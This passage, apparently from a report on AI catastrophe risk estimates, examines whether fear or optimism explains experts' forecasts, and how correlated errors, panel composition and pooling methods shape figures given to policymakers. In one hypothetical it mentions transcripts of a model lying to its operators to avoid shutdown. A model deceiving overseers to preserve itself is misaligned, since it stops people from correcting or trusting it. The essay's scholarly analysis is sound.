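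A sample of this size would be large enough for a useful test of dispositional optimism. If the true correlation between optimism scores and estimates of catastrophe were 0.25 in either direction, a survey of 125 researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. For an equal chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, which would account for only 1% of the variance, a survey would need nearly 800 researchers.

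## When a predictor counts against an estimate

Suppose a survey of 800 AI researchers finds that pessimists give higher estimates of catastrophe than optimists do. It is tempting to conclude that the high estimates are just gloom. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which means an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

1. Experts' estimates vary with a disposition, such as pessimism.
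2. That disposition does not track the truth about AI, because a pessimist would be just as gloomy if AI were harmless.
3. The estimates therefore deserve less trust.

LeCun argued this way when he spoke of "paranoia" in AI labs, and so does anyone who attributes his calm to his new company.

An old objection to discounting a belief because of what caused it is that this commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease did cause those views, a critic would still have to find flaws in Marx's reasons. But Kahane thinks origins sometimes matter. Someone who flips a coin to decide what to believe has no justification for the belief, and anyone who learns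 that they formed a belief in a similarly unreliable way should stop relying on it.

### Where the argument can fail

A correlation between pessimism and an estimate doesn't establish that pessimism explains the estimate. Kahane argues that an unreliable influence counts against a belief only if it leaves no room for processes that track the truth, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. People can also adopt a belief for a bad reason and later find good reasons to keep it.

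By this standard, nobody has debunked experts' estimates of AI catastrophe. In the German survey of 71 scenarios, experts' ratings of AI's overall value accounted for only 17% of the variance in their ratings of its risk. No survey seems to have compared experts' optimism scores with the probabilities they give for catastrophe.

If fear has only partly influenced an estimate, it can still justify discounting that estimate somewhat. Suppose a researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 30%, and we somehow learned that fear had doubled her odds. Her odds are 3 to 7, so halving them gives 3 to 14, or about 18%, which is much lower but still not a sceptic's estimate.

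The claim that dispositions don't track the truth is also open to question. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who would admire whatever her son did, so her admiration doesn't track his merits. Similarly, the judgment of a person who would call any new technology dangerous doesn't track the actual danger. But unease about AI in particular may come from experience. An engineer who has watched several models fail to follow instructions may distrust the next one before she can say why.

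Even a fixed temperament can make someone more accurate if most people err in the opposite direction. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a study in which psychology students took 55 days on average to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had expected and seven days longer than their worst-case forecasts. A pessimistic student who added three weeks to every forecast would have been more accurate than most of her classmates, even if her pessimism came only from temperament. Nobody knows whether AI experts as a group are too hopeful or too fearful, so we can't assume that a pessimistic temperament makes their estimates worse.

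Some also dispute the last step, from the premises to less trust. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people with good reasons for a belief can consider themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) replies that evidence of one's own error is still evidence. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though hypnosis has no bearing on where Maine's capital is.

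Vavova also thinks that many irrelevant influences are harmless, since otherwise hardly any belief would survive. The hard cases resemble that of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction about language that Harvard-trained ones rejected, although both groups knew the same arguments. An AI researcher could likewise worry that her doctoral supervisor or safety fellowship shaped her estimate. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) calls it a "gray case" when learning about such an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. On present evidence, most estimates of AI catastrophe are gray cases.

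An estimate's origin matters more when other people can check less of the estimate. Kahane points out that in ethics reasons eventually run out and people fall back on intuition, which is where debunking has the most force. Something similar happens with probabilities. Two researchers may agree about every argument and experiment, yet one may estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 30%. Nobody can check the step from the evidence to the number as they would check a proof, so evidence about temperament is more relevant to the number than to the arguments.

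Even a successful debunking argument wouldn't show that the risk is low. Kahane stresses that such an argument removes the justification for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. If we threw out every estimate of 30% because fear had produced it, we would learn nothing new about AI.

### A frightened researcher who says 30%

Ines, a hypothetical researcher, is afraid of AI and puts the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 30%. In a survey of many people like her, fear would correlate with high estimates. This correlation has four possible explanations.

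An expert's fear may have shaped her estimate, which is the case the debunking argument assumes. For example, she might have seen a film about killer robots as a child and based her estimate on the dread it left. Without that dread, the same evidence would have led her to say 5%.

An expert's fear may also be a result of her estimate. A researcher might be calm until she spends a year studying the arguments, concludes that the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and becomes afraid, as most people would. Her fear is then no reason to discount the estimate, because it comes from believing it.

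An expert's knowledge may have shaped both her fear and her estimate. Ines tests unreleased models, and she read transcripts in which a model lied to its operators to avoid a shutdown. The transcripts frightened her immediately and later raised her estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Her fear is then a sign that she has seen relevant evidence, so people who haven't seen it should take her estimate more seriously. This could explain Field's finding that experts who know more about AI safety concepts are more concerned.

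Selection can create a correlation between fear and high estimates even if neither affects the other. Suppose that 200 of 400 researchers are afraid and 200 are calm, and that in each group 100 people put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and 100 put it at 1%, so fear doesn't predict estimates. Now suppose a survey on AI risk attracts frightened people who want to warn others and calm people who want to rebut them. Half of the frightened people who say 30% and half of the calm people who say 1% reply, but only a tenth of the others do. Among the 60 frightened respondents, 50 say 30%, compared with 10 of the 60 calm ones. The survey would find a strong correlation that doesn't exist among the 400 researchers.

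A different kind of selection would reverse the correlation, so that fear predicted lower estimates. If a safety institute recruited everyone from the original 400 who was either afraid or said 30%, all its calm members would say 30%, but only half of its frightened members would.

The explanations can also combine. Fear might lead Ines to read about AI risk, her reading might raise her estimate, and the higher estimate might frighten her more. A hypothetical pill that removed her fear but left her knowledge unchanged would help tell the simple cases apart. Her estimate would fall if fear had produced it, and would stay at 30% in the other three cases.

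### Calm needs explaining too

Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made an early attempt to apply research on the affect heuristic to AI, using his own initial lack of worry as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". He expected greater benefits from nanotechnology than from engineered viruses, and worried about it less. After he worked through the problems in detail, his view of the benefits was much the same, but his worries had reversed, and the more powerful technologies now seemed to have the more difficult risks.

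Yudkowsky suggests that expecting benefits made the risks look small to him, as it did to students who read one-sided texts about nuclear power. His account is a plausible example of a low estimate that came from a favourable feeling, but one person's memory can't establish what caused his calm or whether his later worry was better founded.

Calm can also come from never having seen a disaster. Yudkowsky cites research on flood-plain residents, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people take fewer precautions, and the floods that do come cause so much more damage that the average yearly loss goes up. The residents' calm accurately reflects their experience, but they haven't experienced the worst flood that could happen. The same is true of anyone who feels calm about human extinction because it has never happened.

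Feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Yudkowsky writes that people who would be horrified by a proposal to wipe out Britain "will discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm". He presents this as a personal impression, but it fits experiments in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

If we correct estimates for fear, we should also correct them for calm. Suppose fear has doubled Ines's odds and calm has halved those of a colleague who says 1%. Correcting both estimates puts Ines at about 18% and her colleague at about 2%. The ratio of her odds to his falls from 42 to about 11. They still disagree substantially, and the correction doesn't show who is right.

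People are unlikely to apply such corrections fairly. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* reports an experiment in which participants were more sceptical of scientific explanations of their own beliefs if the explanations appealed to abnormal functioning. They were less sceptical of such explanations for beliefs they opposed. An expert may therefore accept that an anxiety disorder explains the other side's estimates but reject an equally well-supported diagnosis of his own side.

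Yudkowsky fears that learning about biases can give people another accusation to use against their opponents. He advises critics to find an opponent's factual errors first, and asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" That is good advice about arguments, which critics can inspect, but it is less helpful when two people accept the same facts and reach different probabilities.

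### What optimists and pessimists say they disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the disagreement in what people say. They collected 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews, often about AI. The episodes were released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently summarised each guest's views on AI's effects and broke them down into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. The process extracted 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

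On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as contradictory. They then identified 12,761 "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. The table compares the average make-up of these disagreements with that of the premises in the same pairs.

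| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| What a term means | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up two-thirds of the root disagreements, and values only about a ninth. The models found three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Values accounted for a larger share, about 30%, in debates about AI companionship.

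The thousands of disagreements come from fewer than 200 conclusions about existential risk, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations. Koçak and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for this, and the main pattern remained. The pattern also matches the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration.

These results don't rule out that feelings influence the estimates. Feelings are unlikely to show up as a difference in values, since nearly everyone on both sides considers extinction terrible. The affect heuristic concerns how dangerous people judge a thing to be, so it should affect forecasts and causal claims, which are what the two sides disagree about. For example, a person who likes AI may find it easier to believe that good systems will stop rogue ones.

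After adjusting for topic, the odds that a conclusion on the podcast was pessimistic rather than neutral were about 43% lower for industry leaders than for academics, and about 55% lower for technical staff in industry. However, this analysis covered every AI topic, from jobs to companionship, so it doesn't show that people in industry see less risk of extinction. The anonymous 2023 survey of AI researchers found the same median for industry and academia. Podcast guests, by contrast, speak in public, sometimes about their own products, and are chosen by a host. Women on the podcast were also pessimistic less often than men, the reverse of the usual finding about risk, which is another reason not to treat the guests as typical.

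### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views, and note that the reasoning people express may differ from the private reasoning that produced their opinions. People can be wrong about their own reasons without lying. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. Yudkowsky reports that in later studies of such effects, participants typically denied that the irrelevant information had influenced them.

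People also tend to settle on an answer sooner than they realise. Dale Griffin and Tversky asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each. On average they gave their preferred offer a probability of only 66%, but 23 of the 24 took it. Some of the reasons they considered after giving their estimates probably had little effect on their choice. An AI expert might likewise form an impression early and then spend years collecting arguments for it.

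Readers can't tell from the quality of an argument whether affect or disposition influenced its conclusion. Pessimistic conclusions on the podcast had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. Careful thinkers give detailed arguments, but so do people defending a view they already hold. Kahane distinguishes between someone who adopts a belief for a bad reason and then finds good ones, and someone whose search for reasons is itself biased, but both could publish the same argument word for word.

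### Assigned readings and a public talk

Experiments don't require trusting people's accounts of themselves. Field randomly assigned each expert in his survey one of four short readings. The first was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The second was Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The third was a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with the nine statements about AI before and after reading.

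Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. The emotional scenario produced much the same response as the magazine article. Field thinks this may reflect settled worldviews and some defensiveness. But many of the experts may already have known the arguments and so had no reason to change their minds. Only 87 of the 111 participants got past the readings. With about 22 people per reading, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

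The Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a clearer result. Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes and the audience's questions for another 13. Of the 89 people who completed the survey before and after the event, 29 raised their estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from about 51% to 57%.

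Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. We would expect this pattern whether the talk worked by informing people or by frightening them, because the experts had heard the information before and a frightening idea loses some of its force with repetition. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group and the audience was self-selected, so the result is weak evidence of how AI researchers would respond.

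### Changing the feeling and nothing else

Field's readings and Soares's talk both combined arguments about AI with emotional material. To find out whether feeling influences estimates, researchers would have to change experts' affect without giving them any information about AI. Nobody seems to have done this with AI experts, but researchers could adapt the newspaper stories that Johnson and Tversky used.

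Researchers could randomly assign AI experts to read either a frightening story about a mountaineering accident or a dull one about a mountain railway. They would then ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Next they would ask how common various accidents and diseases are, to check whether the story affects experts as it affected Johnson and Tversky's participants. Questions about mood would come last to avoid revealing the study's purpose. Because assignment would be random and neither story would mention AI, a difference between the groups' estimates could not be due to knowledge, selection or an effect of the estimates on mood.

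The study would need about 185 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, assuming that the middle half of experts' answers ran from 1% to 20% and that the log-odds of their answers followed a bell curve. Asking everyone for an estimate some weeks earlier could reduce that to about 70 per group if the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8. But experts who remembered their first answer might repeat it, which would hide the effect.

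A further group could test the opposite direction by reading a dry technical report of a new and reassuring safety result. The researchers would measure whether the group's estimates and fear both fell. If both did, new information can change feelings about AI as well as estimates. Both experiments could show an effect, since feeling and estimate may each influence the other.

If the frightening story raised estimates, the size of the increase would roughly indicate how far to discount an estimate made in a bad mood. If it changed experts' moods but not their estimates, passing moods would explain their disagreement poorly, though years of dread or enthusiasm could still have shaped their views in ways that one story can't reproduce. Even if the story doubled the odds experts gave, that would explain very little of the gap between Hinton's 10% and Yampolskiy's 99%.

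## Pooling the estimates and using them in policy

Governments are more likely to see a pooled figure, such as the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, than one researcher's estimate. Pooling reduces the influence of any one person's fear or optimism, but it can't remove a leaning that most of the group shares.

### Why averaging removes only some errors

Shared error is the part of several people's errors that goes in the same direction, so averaging their estimates doesn't remove it. Suppose a hundred people measure a room. If each uses their own tape measure, some measurements will be a little too long and others a little too short, so the average will be more accurate than most of them. If everyone uses the same stretched tape, the average will be off by as much as the tape is.

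Let *s*² be the variance of each expert's error and *c* the correlation between any two experts' errors. The error of the average of *n* estimates then has the variance

*s*²[*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*].

The variance of the summed errors consists of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *cs*², and dividing it by *n*² gives the formula. As the panel grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but *c* does not change.

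Dividing *s*² by this variance gives the number of independent experts the panel is equivalent to, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this result to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
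| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, a hundred experts provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and recruiting another 900 raises that number by less than 0.1. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the upper bounds on the information such a group can provide tend to be "remarkably low".

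A survey could find no correlation between experts' optimism and their estimates of catastrophe even if disposition biases the average estimate. If some experts are gloomier than others, their differences partly cancel in the average. But if everyone who studies AI catastrophe were equally gloomy, gloom would push every estimate the same way, and averaging wouldn't reduce the bias. The survey would miss this effect because optimism scores that don't vary can't predict anything.

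The usual margin of error doesn't include shared error either, because statisticians calculate it from the differences between respondents. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that calculation puts the variance of the average at 0.007*s*², but the true variance is 0.307*s*², so the margin of error should be about 6.6 times as wide.

### How much error experts share

Researchers can measure shared error only when they know the right answers. Delft University of Technology has a collection of studies in which experts answered test questions with known answers as well as the questions of real interest. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, recorded whether each expert's best guess was above or below the true value and correlated these results between experts.

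In a panel of eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after a nuclear accident, the average correlation between experts' errors was 0.55. All eight missed in the same direction on 10 of the 23 test questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected, even allowing for each expert's tendency to guess low. Among five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents, the average correlation was 0.32, though with so few people and questions this could be chance.

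Kallen and Cooke could rule out independence in only 12 of 26 panels. They considered this weaker evidence of shared error than many people would have expected. But those 12 were mostly panels with many test questions, so shared error may have gone undetected in the others. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, later examined the whole Delft collection and found that where experts' judgments were correlated, statistical models that allowed for the correlation produced better forecasts.

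Nobody can calculate the correlation between experts' errors about AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer. But the experts read many of the same papers and attend the same conferences, and some trained in the same fellowships, so a correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable assumption for illustration.

Using AI systems as forecasters, as AIRO does, may not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites two studies from 2025 which found that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models. Forecasts from a hundred similar systems could therefore provide only as much information as forecasts from very few independent forecasters.

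### How the guest list changes the answer

The organiser of a panel also affects the result by choosing whom to invite. In the XPT, the median estimate for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If every member of a panel gave their own group's median, the pooled estimate would depend on how many of each group were invited.

| Experts on the panel | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
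|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 80 | 3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Pooling by the geometric mean of odds means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the hundred odds together, taking the hundredth root and converting the result back to a probability. If one person doubles their odds and another halves theirs, the pooled estimate stays the same.

Raising the number of experts on the panel from 20 to 80 multiplies this average by about 3.5 and the arithmetic mean by 2.7, even though no one's estimate changes. The median rises eightfold, all at the point where experts become the majority. On a real panel, answers would vary within each group, so the median would move more gradually.

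No mix of participants is obviously right. An organiser will invite AI researchers if they think the question is mainly technical, or superforecasters if they think it is mainly about forecasting. Either choice is defensible, and the published figure will partly reflect it.

The choice of average also needs to be justified. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which, while averaging log-odds suits someone who thinks they are all giving noisy readings of the same evidence. Log-odds averaging also gives the most extreme sceptic a lot of influence, since a single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, preferred arithmetic averaging partly for this reason.

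### Ways to improve a pooled estimate

Using the median protects a pooled estimate from a few extreme answers. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that huge errors are much more common in experts' single-number forecasts than a bell curve would suggest. His simulations show that averages of these forecasts may never converge, however many people contribute. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far extreme answers can shift an arithmetic mean, but an average of log-odds has no such limit. The median does assume that about as many people err upwards as downwards, so it will be too high if three-quarters of a panel are too worried.

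Analysts can also reweight the answers, for example by giving more weight to industry researchers if too few of them replied. This assumes that they know the right proportions, and that the industry researchers who replied resemble those who didn't. Reweighting by employer would hardly change the AI Impacts median, because academics and industry researchers had the same median. Reweighting could change the XPT's result a great deal, but analysts wouldn't know the right proportions, because there is no census of people qualified to estimate the chance of human extinction.

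Giving more weight to eminent experts is no better. Roger Cooke, who co-wrote the Delft study, reports in Resources magazine that how well experts forecast doesn't correlate with their citations or status. He developed the classical method, which instead weights experts by how they perform on test questions.

The organiser asks questions from the experts' field to which she knows the answers and they don't. The experts reply with ranges, for instance that they are 90% sure a figure lies between 20 and 60. They score high on calibration if their ranges contain the true value about as often as they claimed, and high on informativeness if their ranges are narrow. The informativeness score prevents experts from doing well just by giving ranges too wide to miss. The organiser multiplies the two scores, drops anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining products so that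 they add up to one.

Suppose Ana scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for informativeness, and Ben scores 0.05 and 2. Multiplying each person's two scores gives 0.5 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, so Ana's judgment gets 83% of the weight and Ben's gets 17%. Ben gets less weight even though his ranges were twice as informative, because his calibration score is only a tenth of Ana's.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the approach on data from 530 experts and 580 test questions. They combined the experts' ranges, weighted by performance, and took the median, which was a 65% improvement over combining the experts' best guesses. With equal weights, the improvement was 46%. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which any survey of AI experts could do.

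Performance weighting is less promising for AI catastrophe. The XPT's resolved questions could serve as test questions, but accuracy on them was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk, so weighting by accuracy would be unlikely to move the pooled estimate far. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that it takes 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts. The method also assumes that experts who do well on test questions, such as predicting next year's benchmark scores, are good at estimating the risk of human extinction, which is doubtful.

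Accounting for the correlation between experts can make a pooled estimate less well calibrated. When Kallen and Cooke tried one such model on the nuclear panel, its calibration score was 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for simple equal weights. The model produced much narrower ranges, and the true values fell outside them too often. Wilson's results for the larger collection are more encouraging, but analysts there had test questions from which to estimate the correlations, which they would have to guess for AI catastrophe.

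Some methods replace the formula with a discussion. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts declare their interests and evidence, give their own judgments, and then try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical method and equal weighting while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. Imagining an impartial observer seems well suited to a subject on which people suspect one another's motives. But the sceptics and worried participants who spent eight weeks discussing AI risk barely changed their views, and the two groups might well have disagreed about what such an observer would believe.

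Organisers can instead report each group's estimates separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. This assumes only that the groups are meaningful, and it lets readers see that the groups disagree. But policymakers still have to decide whom to believe, and they may choose the figure that suits them.

A related remedy is to recruit more kinds of people. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) considers panels made up of clusters of like-minded experts and finds that adding clusters tends to reduce the error. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each cluster and none between clusters. A hundred experts in two clusters of 50 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts, while a hundred in ten clusters of ten are equivalent to nearly 16. A study that already has many AI safety researchers and superforecasters would gain more from adding a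 few nuclear engineers or historians of technology, provided they learned enough about AI to have an informed opinion.

Forecasts conditional on scenarios, like LEAP's, separate how fast AI will progress from how dangerous fast progress would be. The panel's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If these were the only two possibilities, a government would put the overall risk at 4% if it gave rapid progress a 25% chance, and at 8% if it gave it a 75% chance. It could revise the chance of rapid progress as evidence came in. The method assumes that people can set aside their own expectations when they imagine a scenario, and it doesn't correct errors they share within a scenario.

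### Correcting for temperament

If researchers found that optimists give lower estimates, analysts might want to remove the effect of optimism from the pooled figure. They would first need to show that optimism causes the difference, and then to determine the level of optimism at which people judge this risk correctly.

Suppose that each additional five points on the 24-point optimism scale halves the odds an expert gives for extinction, and that a panel with an average score of 15 has a pooled estimate of 3%. Adjusting every expert to a score of 15 leaves the pooled estimate at 3%, while adjusting them to 10 raises it to 5.8% and adjusting them to 20 lowers it to 1.5%. The data show how steeply estimates change with optimism, but they fit all three adjustments equally well.

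The average person's temperament isn't a safe neutral point. Weinstein's students were, on average, too optimistic about their own lives, and the thesis writers in the study Yudkowsky cites would have made better forecasts if they had been gloomier. The middle of the scale isn't safe either, because the psychologists who designed it weren't trying to identify the temperament of the people who best predict disasters.

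Analysts could look for a neutral point using forecasts whose outcomes are now known. If experts with a score of 12 were right on average about the pace of AI progress, 12 would be a sensible reference point for that subject. It might be wrong for catastrophe, because a temperament that makes someone accurate about benchmark scores could still make them too hopeful that governments will respond to a warning. The same difficulty applies to attitude toward AI and to professional role. Analysts can give academics and company engineers equal weight, but they have no reason to think that the truth lies halfway between the two groups' estimates.

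### A panel of 272 experts

In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published a study that pooled estimates from 272 experts and addressed them to policymakers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own over several rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a future in which governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

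If nothing changed, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five of them: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. It was at least 5% for every risk. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many frameworks for governing risk and would probably trigger mandatory precautions.

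These figures depend on the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something hard to measure, such as democracy. That threshold is far lower than the XPT's. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but did more than $100 billion of damage, so an AI accident on that scale would qualify. The XPT's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%, and much of the gap between these and the Delphi figures must come from the definition. Readers who see only "more than 10%" and "catastrophic" could miss this.

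The panel's composition may also have raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database and through participants' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel, about 40%, presumably nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be more worried than others. Experts also rated only the risks they said they had relevant knowledge of, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. People who chose to study AI-enabled weapons, for example, may be especially worried about them.

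The answer format could also have affected the averages. An expert with no idea how severe a risk was might have spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest average for any risk (21.5%). The experts clearly didn't all answer this way, since the averages differ between risks, but even a few such answers would raise a low average. Reporting means instead of medians also gave the most worried respondents more influence. Giving a second group a scale with more levels of moderate harm would show how much the format matters.

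The 95% interval around the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It reflects how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, but not any error that such experts share. Seeing one another's answers may increase shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites an experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence brought people's estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

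The 18 figures can't simply be added up either. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same event would set off all of them, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how the risks were related, and they warn against inferring a high overall probability.

The paper lists other limits. The experts had no record of accurate forecasting, 79% were from Europe or North America, and the levels of harm may not be equivalent, since "authoritarian lock-in" could be much worse than a million deaths. The descriptions of the two futures were so short that experts may have imagined different policies. The study also didn't cover what precautions would cost or which would work.

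A footnote says that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that 10% is only a reference level. This is in tension with the claim about intolerable risk, because rules about tolerable risk are easiest to apply when engineers can estimate how often something fails, and a panel's average belief is not that kind of estimate. But the claim might still hold after a large correction. If the panel had overestimated tenfold, a 1% chance of a million deaths would still mean 10,000 expected deaths in five years. The study doesn't establish whether the right correction is tenfold, a hundredfold or none.

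### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom and that an expert's hunch is not enough to do so.

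A forecaster, they say, can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents involving similar drivers. But there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and we can learn little from the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution about whether people could control a superintelligent machine. The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids this way because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

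The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100, and that participants' written reasons contained speculation rather than quantitative models. In their view, a good forecasting record doesn't help, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something so different.

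Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's track record can't be used to detect exaggeration of small risks. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but the second never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to show that the first is better, depending on the scoring rule.

These numbers depend on an unfavourable set-up in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, and all of them concerned such rare events, about 800 questions would be enough under a rule that penalises squared errors. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore difficult but possible to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point still holds, because someone who is good at forecasting rare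 floods may have no special insight into AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that pooling the estimates doesn't make them reliable, because most forecasters may share the same biases. They say that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their careers among others who believe it. Forecasters also overlap with effective altruists, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor offer these as plausible reasons for bias and don't measure any of them. They leave out reasons why experts might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule may be fair in political argument, but it is a poor way to find out whether the pooled estimate is too high, because that depends on biases in both directions.

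One of their reasons for expecting exaggeration is weaker than it looks. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who says 0% suffers an infinite penalty if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range. But if she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, her best answer is the average, about 5%, because events that really fit that description would happen about 5% of the time. This answer is well above the midpoint of her range on a log-odds scale, which is about 1%, but it isn't an exaggeration.

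Narayanan and Kapoor also advise anyone who does use the XPT to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts'. Results published since then weaken that advice, because the experts predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

### Deciding without an agreed probability

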